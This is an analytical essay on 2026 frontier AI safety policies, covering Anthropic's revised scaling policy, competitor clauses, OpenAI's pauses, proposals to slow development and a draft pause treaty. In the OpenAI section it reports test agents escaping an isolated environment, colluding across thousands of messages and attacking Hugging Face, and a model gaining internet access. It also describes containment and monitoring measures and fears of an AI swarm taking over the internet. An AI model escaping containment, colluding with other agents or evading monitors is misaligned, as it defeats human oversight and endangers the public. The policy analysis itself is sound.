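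The automation of AI research was the hardest threshold to judge. Under the 2025 rules, a model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to explain how it had dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that ruling this possibility out was "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like, and it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one.

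Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company defends the decision as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on all the leading developers together, so one developer's restraint does little good unless the others join in. If one stops to improve its safeguards and the rest do not, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated the things it will do whatever happens from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

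The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected that a careless rival might overtake it during a pause, and it preferred not to be bound if that happened.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still contains promises to delay under certain conditions. An appendix describes three scenarios.

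| Scenario | What Anthropic must believe | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
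| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise applies when a company is well ahead of its rivals and so loses least by waiting. The second is a conditional commitment to join a group of careful developers. Neither applies when a rival is close behind and at least one of the leading developers is careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for. Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which is not a promise to do so.

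The evidence required also makes Anthropic more likely to continue. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models, and Anthropic has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding strong evidence of good safeguards at each one. The chance that it will find such evidence for all four is only 41 per cent, even if all four are being careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

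A delay in the first scenario would also use up the lead that justified it. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and stops counting its lead as significant once it falls to three months. If the rival keeps working at the same speed, the obligation to delay would last about three months. A safety problem that takes a year to solve would still be unsolved when it ended. The arrangement makes sense if the main fear is losing to a careless rival, but the rival's progress can end the delay before the safety work is finished.

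The first two scenarios also depend on the meaning of "highly capable", which Anthropic has revised twice since February. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has at least doubled and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, if ordinary progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubled progress is equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

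In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not meet this second test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that other causes of slowdown might keep offsetting the acceleration from AI. This is a coherent definition of a runaway process, but it means AI could take over much of the research without meeting the threshold, as long as it had not replaced the whole research staff. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

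### Whether dropping the pause was right

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but later viewed it more favourably. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. The old promise had made it embarrassing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and a pause would have shown the public and governments that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company called the risk too high and then justified going ahead would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

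Williams and Freund were less troubled than some critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and because the exception had in principle always made its commitments conditional. But Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and some of them lost trust in its other commitments when it turned out not to be. They think a company that blames a collective action problem should also push harder for regulation, since it cannot solve the problem alone.

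They point out in the policy's favour that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. In their view, the company had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and report more. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

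The argument that the new policy encourages candour is stronger than it may look. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic into expensive security work or a pause, which gave its evaluators a reason to avoid that finding. They can now admit to a danger with much less disruption to the company, though the admission also achieves less. An outside judge would ease this trade-off, because someone with nothing to lose from a pause could report a danger even when the report would have serious consequences for the company.

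The collective-action argument is weaker for short pauses than for long ones. A company that stops for a month is unlikely to lose its ability to do safety research, but one that stops for a year might well lose its place at the frontier, and with it some influence over how others behave. The argument also depends on rivals' behaviour being fixed, but withdrawing a believable promise can make them less willing to stop. Nobody knows how much weight OpenAI or Google gave to Anthropic's promise, but Anthropic's policy was the first of its kind and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones.

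### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, prohibits the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

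*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the 2025 revision also lets OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the competitor has done this, and it must announce the change publicly. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's 2024 exception also let the company loosen its rules in response to a rival's conduct, but OpenAI's version does specify how far the rules may loosen, though OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met those limits.

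Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework recommended some protections for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether other companies did the same. The framework did not specify what a rival would have to do, or how far Google DeepMind could weaken its own protections in response.

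If every leading company may relax its safeguards when another does, one company's lapse can spread to the rest. Anthropic's promises to match better safeguards are meant to spread improvements instead, but they require more evidence and have narrower terms.

The law may give companies a reason to keep their most demanding promises in voluntary documents. California can penalise a developer for breaking the safety framework it publishes to comply with state law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes, but maintained that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain calls the legal version watered down. Among other things, the legal version omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI would therefore face more legal risk for breaking the weaker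 document than the stronger one.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, but not because of anything a rival had promised or done. In July it revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be separate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but did not stop it. It suspended testing in early July, after the agents crashed an internal server, and resumed on 7 July.

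At about the same time, OpenAI found early signs that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both developments as evidence of growing risk. By then the company had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It had also put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

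OpenAI paused partly because its Preparedness Framework required it to stop development at the Critical level. But the framework contained no standard for starting again. OpenAI had planned to write the safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, and had not written them when it began to suspect that Astra had reached it. It had to design the safeguards and decide what would be sufficient during the pause.

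OpenAI's conditions for restarting were mostly engineering tasks. Many jobs would stay on hold until the company had moved them to more secure computing environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which now checks a model's internal activity at every step and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. The Next Web put the extra computing cost at roughly 20 per cent.

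OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI had placed there. By then the company was planning to release Astra with stronger safeguards.

The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the barriers, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI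 had concluded isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

Both pauses had internal causes that the company could observe directly, and it could fix the immediate problems alone. A competitor-based condition instead requires a judgement about another company's private work, and it may never be met. The pauses suggest that a leading developer can stop alone for a week or two without losing its place, but they give little indication of whether one would stop for six months. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI wrote, "The point is not to stop progress." It later described its pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and called for limits that would apply to every leading developer.

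### The same company writes, judges and amends

Hamilton worried about a government that judged for itself whether the danger continued. These companies judge for themselves whether the condition for stopping is met, and they can also rewrite it without a public vote like the one Congress needed to extend the draft. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of its safety policy propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years.

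Some people outside management have a say. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model largely because competitors are taking similar risks, its board and the trust must approve the report that justifies the decision. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review. But the reviewer can criticise the decision, not block it, and Anthropic chooses the reviewer with the trust's approval.

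OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power. It belongs to the non-profit's board and can halt a release even when the company's thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for delays twice and had met no resistance. That is better evidence of restraint than any competitor clause has produced. But the committee's independence is limited. Its members work part-time, there is no public sign that it has its own staff, and as of September Kolter was the only non-profit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board.

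A promise that a company can withdraw also reassures a rival less. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a company would honour its promise to stop as currently written, but also a 25 per cent chance each year that the company will drop it. There is then a 45 per cent chance that the promise will still exist in two years and that the company will honour it. That is below the two-thirds threshold in the first assurance game described earlier, so the rival would carry on, even though it believes the company is fairly sincere today.

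Companies have good reasons to revise these policies. In 2023 nobody knew how to test for most of the dangers, and a company that had to keep its first thresholds forever might have paused unnecessarily or ignored them. But a company could make a promise harder to abandon and still be free to correct mistakes, for example by committing to give months of notice before weakening it, as a country must before leaving the 1963 test ban treaty. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it could withdraw a promise and announce the change on the same day.

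## Offers to slow AI development if rivals do the same

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026 because it did not want to stop while careless rivals carried on. That year, the heads of several AI companies said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Most recommended that somebody arrange a joint slowdown, and the few who promised to do anything themselves made only small promises.

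### From Davos to the employees' statement

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. A single company or government could keep that condition from being met by refusing to join. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would also like more time, but thought an enforceable agreement with hostile countries would be very hard to reach.

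In June, Anthropic said that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This condition depends on a much smaller group than the whole world, and it requires proof. But "expect to" expresses a forecast rather than a promise, and the statement doesn't specify which companies count as near the frontier.

Offers of this kind also share a weakness in that each requires another company to slow down first. Until one does, the company making the offer gives up nothing. If every company makes the same offer, they can all keep going without breaking their word.

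In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories said society might need to buy time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the technical or governance tools to control the pace of development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

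They did not promise to slow down, but they included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and others with a large say in what their companies do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, some of which had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was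 more capable but no better behaved could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

Amodei had seen little point in earlier calls for a pause, because in 2023 nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to sustain a deception, so researchers could learn little about deception from them. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thought that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels, it could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would continue training models but take longer to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

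Amodei's plan had three steps. In the first, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, including an office, a badge and a laptop, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this step, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of other companies. He made no promise about the other two steps.

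In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast they progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, taking into account how hard it would be to verify.

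Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals replied within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis said the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through. Neither made a promise in the replies Berkowitz quotes, but Sam Altman did. Wheatley (2026) prints his full post in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI "will do the same" on embedded evaluators.

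Altman soon explained that by pacing he meant progress that would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety reviews have significant costs. This standard is weak because any company that already spends something on safety could meet it without changing its plans. A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had gone a little further in a policy post that supported international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop.

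Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, although Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July statement. His opposition affects any offer that depends on what other companies do. If Meta counts as near the frontier, it can keep Anthropic's June condition from being met by not slowing down. Otherwise, Meta will gain on the companies that do slow down.

### How far democracies can slow

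Amodei wrote that without China's participation, companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. If they slow by more, he wrote, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk".

Suppose American companies are four months ahead and Chinese companies keep working at full speed. If the Americans drop to half speed, their lead shrinks by half a month every month and runs out after eight months. At three-quarters speed, it lasts 16 months. In both cases the Americans give up four months of progress, so the size of the lead determines the total delay, and the companies can choose only how to spread it out.

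Four months is a realistic figure. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, puts the American lead in AI research at a few months. But Amodei wanted an extra year or two, so by his own limit, slowing within democracies can provide only part of that time. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or a longer lead.

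Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the gap is even wider. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and expects that learning to build superintelligent AI safely will take many years of slowdown. On that estimate, no lead the United States could plausibly have would be long enough, and an international deal is probably necessary.

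Parrack thinks Amodei is measuring the wrong lead. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and this advantage should matter more as AI does more of the research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Because research can't be fully split into parallel tasks, the American company might be only 1.9 times as fast. Even so, it could let its lead shrink and still match the Chinese company's pace with a fraction of its computers, then use the rest for safety.

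The same advantage applies to using AI. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If China puts half a unit into research, an American company can match it with half a unit. That leaves the United States with 8.5 units for running AI in its economy and armed forces and China with half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1.

Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow companies much. OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, some of which a steadier company might have avoided. Slower development would also give American companies time to secure their models, since a lead is worth little if a rival can quickly steal it.

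Parrack's argument makes a longer slowdown look feasible, but it depends on America keeping its advantage in computing power. Export controls on chips might fail. China might also pool its computers in a single project while American companies divide theirs between competing ones. And a nine-to-one ratio in computing power doesn't measure a lead in ideas, which a follower can copy without owning the chips used to produce them.

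There was little sign of a Chinese offer to match the American ones. The day after Amodei's essay, Berkowitz reported that nobody in China was having the same sort of moment. Later in September the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it, but a hotline would not oblige either country to slow down.

Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates. The controls may lengthen democracies' lead over China and so allow them to slow down for longer. They may also make an agreement less attractive to China, which would give up the chance to catch up while still facing limits on its supply of chips.

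People can mistake an explicit proposal for a mutual pause for a proposal to pause unilaterally. The American blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models, while people in both countries keep using existing ones. The opponent keeps answering that China will race ahead during the pause. The exasperated supporter would rather discuss whether China might refuse to sign, or might sign and then cheat, which are serious objections to the actual proposal.

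### What the companies did without a law

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who responded to Amodei's essay by arguing that adversaries would use a slowdown to catch up. Late the same night, he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit.

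This is a less decisive test of sincerity than it sounds, because a company in an assurance game may sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first. But Sacks identified a real difficulty, since a company that only wants its rivals restrained can publish the same essay.

There were also commercial reasons for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race. It had become profitable, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. Karpf would keep the idea of slowing down but take the decision about pace away from people like Amodei.

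Anthropic and OpenAI have both given independent evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now had access like that of employees. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR and three other organisations as evaluators. The companies can remove some confidential material from what the evaluators publish.

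This exchange is the closest thing in 2026 to Charles Osgood's scheme of small first steps that a rival can check and match. The companies gave up some privacy but did not slow down. The exchange could make larger steps easier, because METR now works inside two competing companies and could in principle tell each of them whether the other had slowed down.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) discussed what a law should contain in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Taken literally, this promise does not depend on rivals and so goes further than Anthropic's current formal policy, but it would take effect only if Anthropic changed its own opinion.

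Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would have access to every frontier company. The government could block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk. He also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. An agency could extend this period.

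The waiting period addresses the part of the process that worries Amodei most. If each model helps build the next as soon as it is ready, every improvement speeds up the one after it. A delay between generations slows this cycle and gives people time to examine each model before it helps build the next.

As first steps, Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day waiting period and to delay one run of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks. Lifland estimated what these measures and the proposed legal minimum would achieve. The estimates for waiting periods assume that the periods stay in force while AI progress accelerates.

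| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In Lifland's model, postponing the pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. But even if they are too low by half, the voluntary measures would delay dangerous capabilities by weeks, compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

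Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei would instead block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. A cap has the advantage that inspectors can count computers more easily than they can judge safety, much as missile inspectors counted launchers. But it would apply to all companies equally, which careful ones might resent.

By early December, the offers of the year stood as follows.

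| Offer | Who would slow | Condition | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January | The whole field | Every company and country joins | Left open |
| Anthropic, June | Anthropic | Others near the frontier verifiably do the same | Left open |
| Employees' statement, July | Nobody yet | Governments help to develop the tools | Part of what the tools are for |
| Amodei, September | Companies in democracies | They agree on limits, with government support | Embedded evaluators |
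| Amodei, November | Frontier companies under US law | Congress passes the law | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic's trial, November | Anthropic | None | Anthropic, with METR's staff on site |

Anthropic's trial is by far the smallest of these. It is also the only one that led anyone to slow down, and the only one that did not require someone else to act first.

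### A pledge for researchers

In May 2026 a proposal appeared online for researchers to arrange a slowdown without their employers. People at the frontier companies would sign a pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months, which would take effect only once enough of their peers in each company had signed. They might take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

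Suppose a walkout requires 50 signatures at each of three laboratories. If 60 people have signed at the first, 55 at the second and 49 at the third, nobody walks out, although 164 people are ready to stop. One more signature at the third laboratory would start a walkout of 165 people.

A single threshold of 150 across all three laboratories would be easier to reach but would give less protection. The first two laboratories could reach it with 80 and 70 signatures, and their researchers would then walk out while everyone in the third kept working. The separate thresholds remove the worst result in the assurance game, which is stopping alone, so a researcher can sign without first guessing what the others will do.

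However, any one laboratory can hold up the rest. The proposal listed seven possible participants, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each independently had a 70 per cent chance of reaching its threshold, the chance of all seven doing so would be about 8 per cent. Leaving out the Chinese companies would improve the odds, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign.

Someone would also have to verify each signer's employer without the employer finding out. The public count would identify the laboratories only by letters, but the proposal included no risk-free way to confirm a work email address. Signers who changed jobs would have to withdraw their names, so one resignation could drop a laboratory with exactly 50 signatures below the threshold.

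Signing also doesn't guarantee a walkout. Each signer would still have to decide whether to risk dismissal, and a foreign researcher who loses a job in the United States may have 60 days to find another sponsor. Companies might also manage for a while without the researchers who walk out. An early objection to the plan was that progress may depend more on computing power than on people, and this objection becomes more plausible as AI does more of the research.

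The person who made the proposal was asking for comments and did not intend to run the scheme. It would have begun with a survey asking researchers under what circumstances they would take part. A public count might be useful even if it never reached the threshold, because it would show how many people would make a personal sacrifice. The 1,171 signatures on the July statement show only how many were willing to ask the government for help.

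### The argument over stopping alone

In November, Alexander's post *Against SURA* started a dispute about whether anybody should stop before the others agreed to. SURA is short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander describes its supporters as thinking that companies, employees and countries worried about AI are morally obliged to stop, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

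Alexander would prefer a global pause, but he thinks it will probably not happen, so he also wants a fallback. The companies that care most about safety would stay ahead of the others, pause together shortly before AI became very dangerous, and use their lead to make one system safe. They would release it just before the careless companies caught up. If the careful companies stop now, or their most worried employees resign, there will be no lead to use. On this view, demanding a unilateral stop damages the fallback and improves the chances of a global pause only slightly, if at all.

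Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that things could go well in many ways without a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks the two plans conflict less than Alexander believes. He argues that people who resign and explain why can help win support for a pause and also make the remaining companies take safety more seriously. He also objects that the fallback ignores how the careful companies affect everyone else's timetable while they build their lead.

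Amodei partly concedes this last point. He writes that Anthropic can raise its rivals' standards more easily when it leads, because applicants and customers then push other companies to copy its safety practices, but that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off. In his view, Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices, and even the best current practices are far from good enough. Amodei says that a company in second place can still raise standards, but less powerfully.

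Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a different objection to the fallback. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that it is equivalent to openly racing for national advantage. In both cases a group decides that powerful AI is dangerous, that it is the right group to have such AI, and that it should therefore hurry. Buterin asks what happens if everyone reasons this way. A Chinese laboratory that thought itself more responsible than its American rivals would have the same grounds for racing, and so would each American laboratory that distrusted the others.

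*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he had never preferred a race. His first choice is a pause by everyone, including governments. His second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies negotiate among themselves, though he accepts that they may fail. He rejects the idea that the better side should give up when bargaining fails. He would like every country to get rid of its nuclear weapons, but he would not ask one to disarm while its enemies stayed armed.

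Pace, an editor at the online forum LessWrong, offers a different nuclear scenario. One country is racing to build an arsenal large enough to cause human extinction and plans to use the threat to seize power. A third country starts racing to build one first and stop it. Pace suggests that a government that foiled the first country's plan would be unlikely to then reward the third country.

The right comparison depends on where the danger comes from. A country does not usually destroy itself by keeping its nuclear weapons during a failed negotiation. If the main danger in AI is a careless or hostile developer, a careful company's lead protects people in a similar way, and that protection is lost if the company stops alone. If building such a system is likely to go wrong whoever does it, the careful company's lead mostly makes the disaster happen sooner. Buterin's test is strongest in the second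 case, because every additional group that decides to race then adds to the danger.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, AI safety researcher Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacks an unusually bad version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities work too. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. It invites others to join and resumes training if they don't. The plan therefore includes a response to a continuing race, which Alexander had found missing.

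The assurance game set out earlier shows the advantage of a reversible first move. In each round, each side gets 4 if both stop and 2 if both continue, and a side that stops alone gets 0. Suppose the contest lasts ten rounds. If both sides always continue, each gets 20. A company that pauses first gets 0 in the first round. If its rival then follows, the company gets 4 in each of the other nine rounds, or 36. If the rival does not follow, the company resumes and gets 18. Pausing is worthwhile if the rival has a better than one in nine chance of following, whereas a company making a single, final choice needed a chance of two in three.

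That result assumes a company can resume where it left off. If a failed pause instead leaves it permanently behind, so that it gets 1 a round afterwards rather than 2, the required chance rises to about 41 per cent. A rival that values a lone lead above joint safety may also not intend to follow. Alexander's worry about wasting a lead is therefore still partly justified, but mainly for long pauses and pauses in a close race.

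Irving also disputes the common view that a company will agree more readily to a conditional pause than to a unilateral one. A company pausing alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, but one that has promised to pause if others do must first decide whether they have, and the evidence will be ambiguous. A rival that has released nothing for three months may have stopped, or it may be halfway through training its next model. The company must also consider what its rivals believe it intends to do. Irving says companies tend not to act on evidence of this kind.

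In Irving's version, the company must still judge whether others have followed, and the answer may be unclear. But under a conditional promise, a company unsure what its rivals are doing keeps working, whereas in Irving's version it has already stopped and must decide to start again. A company eager to resume could interpret unclear evidence in its own favour, so a fixed review date and an agreed test of what counts as following would make the pause more credible.

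Lifland recommends much the same sequence for countries. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. Amodei would instead have democracies slow down only as much as their lead allowed, and keep the export controls, while they explored an agreement.

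Others fear that a pause might never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this unlikely, because a society that expected great benefits from AI would not forget about them. The draft and national emergencies did continue long after the events that first justified them, but the people who ran those programs generally wanted to keep them. Companies bound by an AI pause would stand to make a great deal of money by ending it.

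## How long an agreed AI pause could last and what would end it

If rival governments agreed to pause frontier AI, they would need one exit that let everyone resume once the danger had been dealt with, and another that let a single country leave if the agreement stopped protecting it. The company and employee offers of 2026 contained little about either. A few researchers have worked on the question, and most start from a draft treaty that is far more precise about stopping than about resuming.

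### A draft treaty with no end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would aim to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until it can be done safely. An Executive Council, at first made up of just those two countries, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would do most of the monitoring.

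The draft's main limit is on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover new models well below today's frontier. People could keep using existing models.

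To enforce the limit, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, which is as many short-notice visits as the 1987 missile treaty first allowed. But each inspection would need the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block one on their own soil. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learns under the draft.

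A limit on compute would not work for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²², and so escape monitoring, after about four years at the slow end of that range or 14 months at the fast end. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. It does not restrict specialised work, such as AI for drug discovery.

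Scher and colleagues suggest conditions under which the restrictions might be lifted. These might include a research field with years of success at alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. World leaders could add other requirements, such as a plan for mass unemployment.

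The draft's articles on revision and duration include none of this. They set no end date for the agreement, schedule a review conference every three years, and require the Executive Council's consensus for any amendment. The pause therefore continues by default, and either the United States or China can block an amendment to end it.

Leaving the treaty is even harder. A country must give 12 months' notice and cite extraordinary events, a condition the 1963 test ban also sets. During those months it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After it leaves, the remaining members may still use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes if it starts building superintelligence.

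That follows from the premise that one escape anywhere could kill everyone. It is also the part of the draft that a great power is least likely to accept, and the hardest to enforce against a country with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a bomb after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

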